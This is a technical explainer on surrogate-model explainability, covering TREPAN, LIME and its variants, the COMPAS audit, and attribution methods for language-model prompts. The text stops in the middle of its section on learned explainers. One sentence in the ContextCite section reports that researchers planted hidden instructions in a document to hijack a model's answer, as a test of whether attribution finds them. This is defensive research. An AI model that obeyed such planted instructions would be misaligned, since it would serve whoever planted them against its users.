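R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

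Here f̄ is the target's average output. A perfect match gives 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the average gives 0.

Neither number means much without a baseline. If the target outputs "no" 95% of the time, a surrogate that always outputs "no" agrees with it 95% of the time, but a reader learns nothing from it about who gets a loan. A tree with 97% agreement closes only two fifths of the gap between that baseline and a perfect match. Many targets give one answer far more often than the other. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), two models that predicted whether people earn over $50,000 gave their more common answer in 80% and 81% of cases. *DeforestVis* (2023) also cautions that both measures can fall short on imbalanced data.

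R² already compares the surrogate with a constant, the target's mean output. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the surrogate that always predicts no scores slightly below zero. But a constant is easy to beat. If the target depends mostly on age, a straight line in age will already score well, and a larger surrogate should be judged by how much it improves on that line. R² also depends on how varied the test inputs are. If the surrogate's errors stay the same size while the target's outputs spread out twice as widely, an R² of 0.80 becomes 0.95. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends, for local surrogates, a score that shows whether the surrogate improves on a named reference predictor, and the same idea works for global surrogates.

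A surrogate can also match the target just because both are accurate. If a yes/no target and an unrelated tree are each right 90% of the time, they must agree on at least 80% of cases. *NN2Rules* (2022) measures fidelity separately on the inputs that the target gets wrong, since people often use explanations to find errors. This also excludes cases where the two models agree because both are right. A yes/no surrogate that always gave the right answer would score zero on those inputs.

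### TREPAN

An ordinary tree-growing program divides its examples at every test, so it has very few left for choosing the lower tests. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets has 303 heart patients, and four successive even splits would leave about 19 in each group. TREPAN avoids this shortage because the target can label as many invented inputs as the program needs.

TREPAN first labels the training examples with the network's outputs. At each node of the tree, it generates more inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node and labels them with the network, until it has at least 1,000 examples from which to choose the next test. It samples each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so the individual values are realistic, but some combinations may not be, such as a 25-year-old with a pensioner's medical history.

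The program decides where to grow next by giving each leaf n a priority:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and 90% fidelity has a priority of 0.04. One with 10% of the inputs and 70% fidelity has a priority of 0.03, so the program splits it later, even though its fidelity is lower. A test can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions", such as two out of three symptoms, which would take several ordinary tests to express. The program stops splitting a leaf once there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same label. In the experiments, the tree was limited to 15 tests.

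Craven and Shavlik compared the results with C4.5, a standard program that learned its trees from the true answers.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
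| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155, although TREPAN's tests were more complicated.

The fidelity figures are harder to judge, because Craven and Shavlik don't report how often the network predicted each label or how often the C4.5 trees agreed with it. The promoter result still looks weak, since that tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was supposed to describe.

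Later researchers mostly kept the querying but changed other parts of the method. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) reports that the m-of-n tests are awkward when there are many features, so several successors went back to ordinary tests. Others changed how the program generates its examples.

### Later tree extraction

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs, describing them as clusters that each have their own average and spread. This preserves some of the relationships between features that TREPAN loses. Their program then samples directly from the part of the mixture that reaches a given node. An older algorithm by Breiman and Shang draws inputs from the whole input space and discards those that fail the tests on the path to the node. If one input in a thousand reaches a deep node, that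 algorithm draws about a thousand inputs for each one it keeps.

The new method had higher fidelity than CART, another standard tree program, on all 12 targets in their main comparison. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the new method scored 0.957 and CART 0.945 when the target was a random forest that classified breast cancer. The scores were 0.900 and 0.818 when the target was a random forest trained on prostate cancer data. For a controller that drives a simulated car up a hill, the new tree chose the same action as the controller 81.3% of the time, against 78.6% for CART. Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges to the one that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data. Enough samples therefore remove the error due to sampling, but the resulting tree may still be a poor match for the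 target.

Bastani and colleagues got their most useful result by reading a tree. The target was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated people as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor, who may have started them on preventive care. A clinic that relied on the forest might withdraw that care from people who were benefiting from it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in both the forest and the data. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most important features overall, so a simple ranking would have missed the problem. They overstate what a tree can show, though, when they write that a close enough one "mirrors the computation" in the target, because two models can match in their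 outputs and still compute them differently.

A fidelity score from a small test set could also be high by chance. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculate how many labelled inputs a tree needs to have a 90% probability of matching at least 80% of the target's outputs. A larger tree needs more inputs because more possible trees could fit the sample by chance. If the tree fits every sampled input, they put the number at 124 for a tree with three tests and 321 for one with 18.

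The method was used on four BERT-type language models, which fill in blanks in text. Each model had to choose "he" or "she" for a person described by birth period, region and occupation. The resulting trees depended mostly on occupation, and the most common rule linked nurses to "she". The method's guarantee assumes that some tree of the allowed size reproduces the target exactly, and it covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. There were only 360 possible sentences, so querying them all would have been simpler.

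### Comparing a score with real outcomes

An auditor often can't query the target and has only a file of past cases. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for files that contain people's features, the risk scores they received, and what happened to them afterwards. They fit two readable models to the same file. A mimic model predicts the score, and an outcome model predicts the real outcome. Both have the same form:

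prediction = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ is a curve for one feature, and the last sum adds optional terms for pairs of features. Because the models add up their curves, the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's. A positive difference suggests that people of that age get higher risk scores than their outcomes warrant. Where necessary, Tan and colleagues first rescale the scores so that they rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't). Otherwise, a difference in scale could be mistaken for scores that are too high or too low for some people.

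They checked the method on two scores whose contents were known. One was a simple formula for police stops in New York that added 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score. According to the police, it used eight of the 16 features in the file, and the mimic gave weight to only those eight. The unused features, which included race and sex, did help the outcome model predict outcomes.

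Tan and colleagues then examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida county. The effect of previous offences was similar in the mimic and outcome models. Compared with the outcomes, however, the mimic model's risk estimates were too high for African Americans and women, and too low for white defendants, men, and people aged 18 or 19.

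These are clues about COMPAS, but the mimic did not match it well. Its root-mean-square error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. If the scores were spread evenly over that scale, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.9, so the mimic's R² would be about 0.5. Training on 3,000 more people barely helped.

The most likely reason is that the file lacks something COMPAS uses. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the mimic tends to make large errors on the same people as the outcome model. If it does, both probably lack a feature that affects the score and predicts reoffending. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but doesn't predict the outcome.

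If features are missing, the mimic's curve for race may partly reflect their effect, so the audit can't establish whether COMPAS uses race as an input. Tan and colleagues list other possible causes of the differences. For example, only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20, and COMPAS may be too simple to capture how age interacts with other features. They can't tell which cause is the right one. They also note that past discrimination may have affected who was recorded as reoffending, which makes the outcomes an imperfect standard too.

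### Size against fidelity

A surrogate has to be small enough to read, and a small model often can't reproduce a complicated one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes this trade as a single objective, which in simplified form is to choose the g that minimises

mismatch(g, f) + λ × complexity(g)

Complexity could be the number of rules or the depth of a tree. The number λ sets how much fidelity the user will give up for a simpler surrogate. It depends on the reader, so it can't be calculated from a formula.

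The number of regions a tree needs to match its target closely depends on the target's shape. Loibl studied trees that have a simple additive model in each leaf and use the tests to handle interactions between features. Suppose the target multiplies two features that are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single additive model has an R² of 0. Dividing the inputs into B equal regions, with an additive model in each, raises R² to 1 − 1/B², so two regions give 0.75, four give 0.94 and ten give 0.99. With ten regions, a reader has ten models to read for a target with one multiplication. Loibl found that all four algorithms she compared needed many regions to match smooth interactions closely, which made the trees hard to interpret.

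A separate model can match some targets exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that turns a random forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs on every input. The algorithm has to read the forest's structure, so it is model-specific. That tree may still be too large for anyone to follow.

Language models can now write surrogates, but a closer match to the target can still make a surrogate harder to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. Astra wrote formulas that reached an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard 42-term formula fitted by an analyst. This removed about two fifths of the remaining error,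 but Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang describe such a formula as something to test and say a clinician could not read it at a glance. Giving Astra the weights of two of the models, both neural networks, barely improved the match, from 0.947 to 0.951.

Even a surrogate with an R² of 0.976 can have a serious fault. Liu and Yang planted flaws in 24 of the models, and some of these flaws lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients. If a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, a surrogate that missed such a flaw affecting a tenth of patients, but was otherwise perfect, would still have an R² of about 0.96. Astra found the planted flaws in 69 of 72 runs, but it reported them in a separate list of problems. About 60% of the listed problems that Liu and Yang could check failed their preset test, mostly because the problems were real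 but small.

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, found the same trade-off in transformers that score school essays. They described each essay with 61 measurable features and fitted four kinds of surrogate to the transformers' scores. The three simpler kinds, which combined the features into a few groups or factors, had R² values from 0.26 to 0.86, while random forests reached 0.81 to 0.95. The real gap is probably wider, because only the forests were tested on unseen essays. But a forest of 100 trees is too complex to read, so Hemenway and Wolfe had to explain the surrogate itself, using Shapley values. The feature names can also mislead, since one called "average word frequency" was actually a function of word length.

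### The choice of inputs

A surrogate learns most about the kinds of input that are most common in its training data. In the three-feature loan model, suppose half of the applicants have a stable income, 90% have low debts, and the two are independent. The earlier surrogate, which tests only for a stable income, is then wrong only about the 5% who have a stable income and high debts. It agrees with the target on 95% of applicants, compared with 55% for a surrogate that rejects everyone. But the explanation leaves out debts, even though the target never approves anyone with high debts. If every combination of features were equally common, agreement would drop to 75%, and the person fitting the surrogate would probably add a test for low debts.

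The right set of inputs depends on the purpose. The realistic set shows how the model treats its current applicants, while the even set is better for predicting what happens if the applicants change. It makes sense to report fidelity on both, and separately for any group that matters. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly advises flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, since the surrogate may average out local differences in the target's behavior.

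Engineers often have to limit how many inputs they try in a simulation, because each run can take a lot of computing time. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) uses the Schelling model as an example, in which simulated residents move when too few of their neighbours are like them. The researchers ran the model at a planned spread of settings, fitted surrogates to the results, and applied explainers to the surrogates. Some types of surrogate can add patterns that aren't in the original system. Palar and colleagues point out that random forests produce stepped outputs, which an engineer could mistake for real thresholds in a smooth physical system.

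For a large language model, no sample covers every possible text, so the surrogates for BERT and the essay graders each dealt with one narrow task. Another option is to study an open language model in place of a closed one, without fitting anything to the closed model's outputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models on classification tasks. The models agreed considerably more on the answers than on which parts of the input mattered. Some of the agreement on answers arose because the questions had right answers. But on questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, they agreed more on which parts mattered than on how strongly they favoured the answer.

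## How does a separate model learn what the target does around one input?

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know about that one decision, not the lender's whole model. A local surrogate covers only inputs close to the one in question, so it can be much simpler than a global one. For example, the best linear model of the target that multiplies two features has an R² of 0 when both features range from −1 to 1. But if the first feature is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, a linear model reaches an R² above 0.99, with weights of about 0.5 and 0.8. These weights hold only in that region. Where the first feature is close to −0.8, the second feature's weight is about −0.8.

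In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) use "coverage" to mean the size of the region, and weigh it against fidelity and complexity. Shrinking the region makes a simple surrogate more accurate, but a surrogate that holds only for a tiny region isn't much use. The rest of the procedure is much the same as for a global surrogate, though some methods also give more weight to inputs closer to the one being explained.

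### How LIME works

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the best-known local surrogate. *Why Should I Trust You?* sets out the method, which has five steps:

1. Split the input x into parts that a person can recognise. For a text, these are its words. For a photograph, they are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A list of ones and zeros, x′, records which parts are present, so it starts as all ones.
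2. Make variants of the input by removing parts at random. The program deletes words, or paints over patches in grey.
3. Run the target on each variant and record its output, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger if the variant is closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that uses at most K parts, and read its weights as the explanation.

The target still receives real text or real pixels, and only the surrogate works with the ones and zeros. In symbols, LIME's explanation of x is

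ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

This is the same trade between mismatch, L, and complexity, Ω, as for a global surrogate, except that πₓ makes variants closer to x count more. G is a family of readable models, and argmin means the member of G with the smallest total. For a linear surrogate,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the variants. For each variant, z is the version that the target receives, and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The surrogate's output is g(z′) = w·z′, where w holds one weight per part. D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly a variant's weight falls with that distance. The choice of σ can change the explanation.

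Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other, so it sets a hard limit of K on the number of parts the surrogate can use. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the program picks them with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty on large weights pushes most weights to zero. It then refits the weights of those K parts without the penalty.

The time needed to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the target takes to run. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

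### LIME on the three-feature model

Suppose an applicant to the three-feature lender has a stable income, low debts and a co-signer, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1. With three features there are only eight patterns of removal, so we can use each of them once, with equal weight, instead of sampling. The best linear fit, including a constant, is

g = −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2

The co-signer makes no difference, so each row of this table covers two patterns.

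| Features kept | Target's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x1 only | 0 | 0.25 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

The surrogate is off by 0.25 on each of the eight inputs, so its squared errors add up to 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5. The squared differences between the target's outputs and their average of 0.25 add up to 1.5. R² is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 2/3.

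The surrogate correctly gives the co-signer a weight of 0. It gives x1 and x2 a weight of 0.5 each, though neither has any effect alone. The weight for x1 averages two cases, since removing x1 lowers the output by 1 if x2 is present and by 0 if it isn't. For this applicant x2 is present, so losing the stable income would lower the output by 1, not 0.5, and they would no longer be approved.

A different lender might approve anyone who has a stable income *or* low debts. The same procedure gives this lender the same weights and the same R², and only the constant changes, from −0.25 to 0.25. A bar chart of the weights would therefore look the same for both lenders. But if our applicant lost only one of the two features, the first lender would reject them and the second would still approve them. Giving close variants much more weight would distinguish the lenders, but it would also push both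 of the second lender's weights towards zero, leaving its approval unexplained.

### The 2016 experiments

The best way to check an explainer is to test it on a target whose workings are already known. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, with each prediction depending on at most ten words. LIME used 15,000 variants of each review to pick ten words, and its picks included more than 90% of the words that these models used. A simpler method, which removed the most influential words one at a time, did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output.

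This was a fairly easy test. The explanation could list as many words as the target used, and a logistic regression is itself a linear model whose output is passed through an S-shaped curve. The test also checked only whether LIME found the right words, not whether it gave them the right weights, and by that standard LIME would get a perfect score on both lenders.

Other experiments tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored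 lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side and were good at picking the better one. They did best when a program chose messages whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves, deliberately using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's.

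| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change could come from the second look, though the rise in mentions of snow is large. The flaw was also crude, and nearly half of the students had suspected it from the predictions alone.

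Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, doubt that LIME could establish the role of snow in the husky photograph. They point out that LIME's software paints a removed patch in the patch's own average colour, so removed snow still looks like snow. When they removed all but one patch of the same photograph this way, an Inception network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. When they used black paint instead, the probability was 9%. This is a serious problem for the method, but it doesn't undermine the husky result much. Failing to remove the snow properly would make it look less important than it is, and the classifier's predictions on the 60 other photographs already suggested that it relied on snow.

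Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of their method. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches can't explain why, because the sepia tone belongs to the whole photograph. And if the target is highly nonlinear even very close to the input, no linear surrogate will match it. They suggest measuring the fit on the variants and showing the result to the user. In the lender example, an applicant shown an R² of 2/3 would at least know that the two weights don't fully describe the target's behavior.

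### Rules and trees instead of weights

LIME combines several choices, most of which a user can change independently. *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"; Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) separates three of them: how to describe the input in readable parts, how to sample the variants, and which model to fit to the results.

Sokol and colleagues' main example is LIME's treatment of numbers in a table. Suppose a feature has the value 4 and LIME sorts its values into three ranges: below 2, from 2 to 7, and above 7. The surrogate's weight for that feature then measures the effect of being in the middle range rather than outside it. LIME samples ranges, but the target needs actual numbers, so LIME draws a random value from each sampled range. They identify this step as a source of unnecessary randomness in LIME's explanations, and avoid it by sampling actual numbers first and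 working out the ranges afterwards. This doesn't work for text or images, where a random string of letters or grid of pixels would be meaningless. A decision-tree surrogate doesn't need predefined ranges, because the tree chooses its own cut-off points.

Anchors, a 2018 method from LIME's inventors, replaces the weights with a rule made of a few such conditions. The rule's precision is the share of variants meeting those conditions that get the same output as the original input. For our applicant to the first lender, the rule "x1 present" has a precision of 50%, so Anchors adds x2 to reach 100%. For the second lender, "x1 present" is enough alone. The rules therefore distinguish the two lenders, which LIME's equal-weight fit can't do. They also show where they apply, with the first lender's rule covering two of the eight patterns and the second lender's covering four.

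LORE, also from 2018, fits a small decision tree around the input. It generates variants of the input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the most useful candidates. The path to the applicant's leaf gives a rule for the decision, and nearby paths to the opposite output show what would have changed it. For the first lender, the explanation would be that the applicant was approved for having both x1 and x2, and would have been refused if either had been missing. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists as drawbacks that Anchors can struggle when the target's outputs are complex and that LORE depends on its genetic algorithm.

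LIMEtree also fits a tree, but one that predicts several classes at once. LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, and the reader has to work out how these relate. Sokol and Flach use a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, which a network labels "tennis ball" with 99.56% probability. LIMEtree shows that hiding the patch with the ball switches the label to "golden retriever" with 98% probability. If that patch has to stay visible, hiding two other patches is enough to get "golden retriever" with 91% probability.

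On 100 random photographs, the mean squared error for the top class was 0.0343 for LIME and 0.0069 for LIMEtree, which correspond to typical errors in probability of about 0.19 and 0.08. LIME could use every patch, so it wasn't at a disadvantage here.

Sokol and Flach also offer two ways to make the match exact. The first finds the variant with the fewest hidden patches in each leaf and replaces the leaf's value with the target's real output for that variant. Any rule read from the tree is then exactly right for at least one image, but the tree predicts the other images less well, and the error rises to 0.0144. The second lets the tree grow until every pattern has its own leaf. With ten patches, this takes 1,024 queries, and each further patch doubles the number. The error is then zero, but the tree doesn't simplify anything because it only lists the target's answers. A program can still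 use it to look up answers to "what if" questions.

In a pilot study with eight people, most of whom knew machine learning, participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME. The questions were about how one object in a picture affects the model's confidence in another. Everyone found LIME easy and LIMEtree's trees difficult, and Sokol and Flach conclude that the participants were overconfident about LIME. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the case of the two lenders, where the easier chart to read leaves out what the applicant needs to know.

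### Surrogates that bend

More recent work keeps LIME's procedure but fits models that can follow curves. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree. An ordinary tree sends an income just below a cut-off entirely to one side, whereas a neural tree replaces the sharp cut with a smooth curve, so that income counts partly on both sides. The program grows an ordinary tree on the variants, converts it to a neural tree, and adjusts all the cut-offs together to bring the tree closer to the target. Their target was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the R² of three surrogates on variants around the input, for four of the eight datasets and on average.

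| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Average of all eight | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, but the linear surrogate was clearly better on Ames house prices. A more flexible surrogate therefore isn't always an improvement. On the California data, the ordinary tree achieved most of the neural tree's gain over the linear surrogate. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets.

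*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changed both the surrogate and the sampling. Its surrogate adds up hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which are flat up to a point t and then rise in a straight line. A single hinge can describe a predicted risk that is constant up to age 50 and rises steadily after that. The method draws variants from a ball around the input, rather than drawing them from a wide area and giving the distant ones little weight. LEMON, an earlier method, used the same sampling with a linear surrogate.

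Across five datasets, three kinds of target and six sizes of neighbourhood, the typical error with hinges was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON's typical error was 47% lower than LIME's, which suggests that the sampling accounts for most of the improvement. The hinges reduced the remaining error by 32%, although LEMON was better in two of the 90 comparisons.

These gains are in the surrogate's predictions, which the user may not see. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare explanations, they reduce each neural tree to a list of feature importances, and a user who gets only this list sees nearly the same kind of bar chart that LIME produces. For the first lender, a surrogate with a term for x1 × x2 would match every output exactly, but an applicant benefits only if the explanation shows that term instead of splitting its effect equally between x1 and x2.

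### Explaining a language model's answer

The same procedure works on a language model's prompt, as long as the surrogate has a number to predict. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose a model has answered a question from a long article. ContextCite removes about half of the article's sentences at random, computes the probability of the original answer given the rest, and repeats this with other random selections. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit. A Lasso regression then predicts this value from which sentences are present, and its weights are the sentences' scores.

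Only a few sentences usually matter for a given statement, so the regression needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an article of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence once would have taken 98. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives on three datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One alternative, which used the models' attention weights, came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi. More runs, up to 256, could improve ContextCite's scores.

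A high score means that a sentence influenced the answer, but the sentence may not support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, while a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. If the model answers from memory, no sentence should get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted hidden instructions in the text to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as most influential more than 95% of the time.

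Many commercial models don't report the probability of a chosen answer. An explainer that sees only text has to construct a number instead, for instance by scoring how similar each new answer is to the original, and the explanation then depends on that score too. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, treats how the explainer gets this number as the main difference between partial access, which includes the answer's probability, and text-only access.

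ContextCite's random removal has the same weakness as the equal-weight fit for the two lenders. Two sentences that the model has to combine can get the same scores as two sentences that repeat the same fact. Separating these cases requires a surrogate with terms for combinations. If s1 and s2 are +1 for a feature that is present and −1 for one that is absent, the two lenders' outputs are

first lender: ¼ + ¼·s1 + ¼·s2 + ¼·s1·s2

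second lender: ¾ + ¼·s1 + ¼·s2 − ¼·s1·s2

Only the constant and the sign of the last term differ. The sign is positive if both features are required and negative if one can replace the other. A linear surrogate has no such term, so it missed the third of the variation that the term accounts for.

A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ possible terms, so an explainer needs a way to find the few that matter. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that if a combination of words is important to a language model's output, smaller combinations of the same words usually are too. By their measure, this held over 80% of the time on two tasks. Decision trees are good at finding this kind of pattern because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore hides random parts of the prompt, fits many small trees to the model's outputs, and converts the trees into a sum like the ones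 above. About 200 terms are enough to match the trees' accuracy.

An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a prompt with 100 parts, and ProxySPEX reaches the same fidelity with about a tenth as many. (Fidelity here is an R² on the model's outputs, which the ProxySPEX paper calls faithfulness.) On average, ProxySPEX's fidelity was 15% to 25% higher than a Lasso's, and it kept improving with more runs after the Lasso had levelled off. It still needs many runs for long texts. The experiments used 768 to 3,072 runs for a prompt of 64 sentences, and 9,216 to 36,864 for a review of 512 words. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that combinations are harder to read than single scores, and that their method does less well when a combination matters but its parts don't matter on their own.

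Another way to reduce the number of runs is to use a smaller model to discard most passages before scoring the rest. *AttriBoT* (2024) does this to approximate the effect of removing one passage at a time. Using an even smaller model or keeping fewer passages makes it faster but less faithful.

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to score single words in long documents. One example is a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's law governs it. With 1,000 variants, plain LIME has far fewer results than weights to estimate. It also removes half of the words at random, so a three-word phrase stays intact in only one variant out of eight. Focus-LIME first runs LIME with a small model, scoring paragraphs and then the sentences inside the highest-scoring paragraphs. It then queries the target, here GPT-4o, with variants that remove words only from the selected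 sentences. For the example contract, the top words included "Governing", "Law" and "Illinois".

Liu and colleagues tested the explanations by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of GPT-4o's answer fell. They averaged the drop over removals of one to 100 words.

| Method | Average fall in probability on contracts |
|---|---|
| Plain LIME, 1,000 queries to GPT-4o | 0 |
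| Small model only, 10,000 queries to it | 0 |
| Focus-LIME, small model narrows the text | 0.481 |
| Focus-LIME, GPT-4o narrows the text itself | 0.489 |

The small model's own explanation was no use for explaining GPT-4o, but the model was nearly as good as GPT-4o at finding the right part of the contract. Narrowing helps less on short texts. It improved the fall in probability by an average of 11.4% for film reviews averaging 228 words. When Focus-LIME could list twice as many words as lawyers had marked as evidence, it found 91% of theirs. This makes it useful for locating a clause, though a model can reach the right answer without using the passage that a lawyer would.

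The narrowing can hide words that matter, and these tests would mostly fail to detect this. Words outside the surviving sentences stay fixed in every variant, so they never get a score. If GPT-4o relied on a clause that the small model ignored, Focus-LIME would attribute the output to other words and would not show that the clause mattered.

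## How can a network be trained to produce explanations directly?

LIME and its successors start again for every input, so a lender explaining 10,000 refusals would fit 10,000 local surrogates, each with its own batch of queries. A learned explainer is a network that is trained once on many inputs and then run once for each new explanation. Researchers call this amortized explanation because it spreads the computation used in training over all the later explanations.

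A learned explainer outputs the explanation itself, while a surrogate outputs an estimate of the target's decision and a person then reads the surrogate's weights or rules. For the applicant (1, 1, 1) and the lender that requires both a stable income and low debts, a surrogate might output 0.75, while a learned explainer might output 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debts and 0 for the co-signer. Nobody reads the learned explainer's weights, so it can be as complicated as the target.

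Training a network to produce explanations is harder than fitting a surrogate, because nobody has a set of correct explanations to train it on, whereas the target's outputs can simply be recorded. The main methods differ in what they use in place of correct explanations.

### Choosing features that preserve the output

L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, trains two networks together. A selector reads the whole input x and picks k features. A predictor receives only those features, with the rest set to zero, and tries to reproduce the target's output. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

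average over x of Σ_y P(y | x) × log g(x_S, y)

P(y | x) is the target's probability for class y, x_S is the input with only the selected features, and g is the predictor's probability for the same class. The sum is largest when the predictor matches the target, so the selector maximizes it by passing on the most informative features.

A feature is either picked or not, so the choice provides no gradient to train with. During training, L2X therefore multiplies each feature by a slightly noisy weight between 0 and 1. To explain a new input, it takes the k features with the highest scores.

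*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the predictor is a surrogate for the target. The user, however, sees only the selector's choice. L2X needs only the target's probabilities on complete inputs, not its gradients, so someone who cannot query the target could still train L2X from a file of the target's past inputs and probabilities.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to pick ten words from each of a set of film reviews averaging 231 words. Given only those words, the target model made the same prediction as it had from the full text for over 90% of reviews. People who read the ten words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, slightly above the 83.3% accuracy reported for people who read whole reviews.

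### Predicting how much the error rises

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, measure a feature's importance by how much worse the target does without it:

Δᵢ = error without feature i − error with all features

ωᵢ = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ

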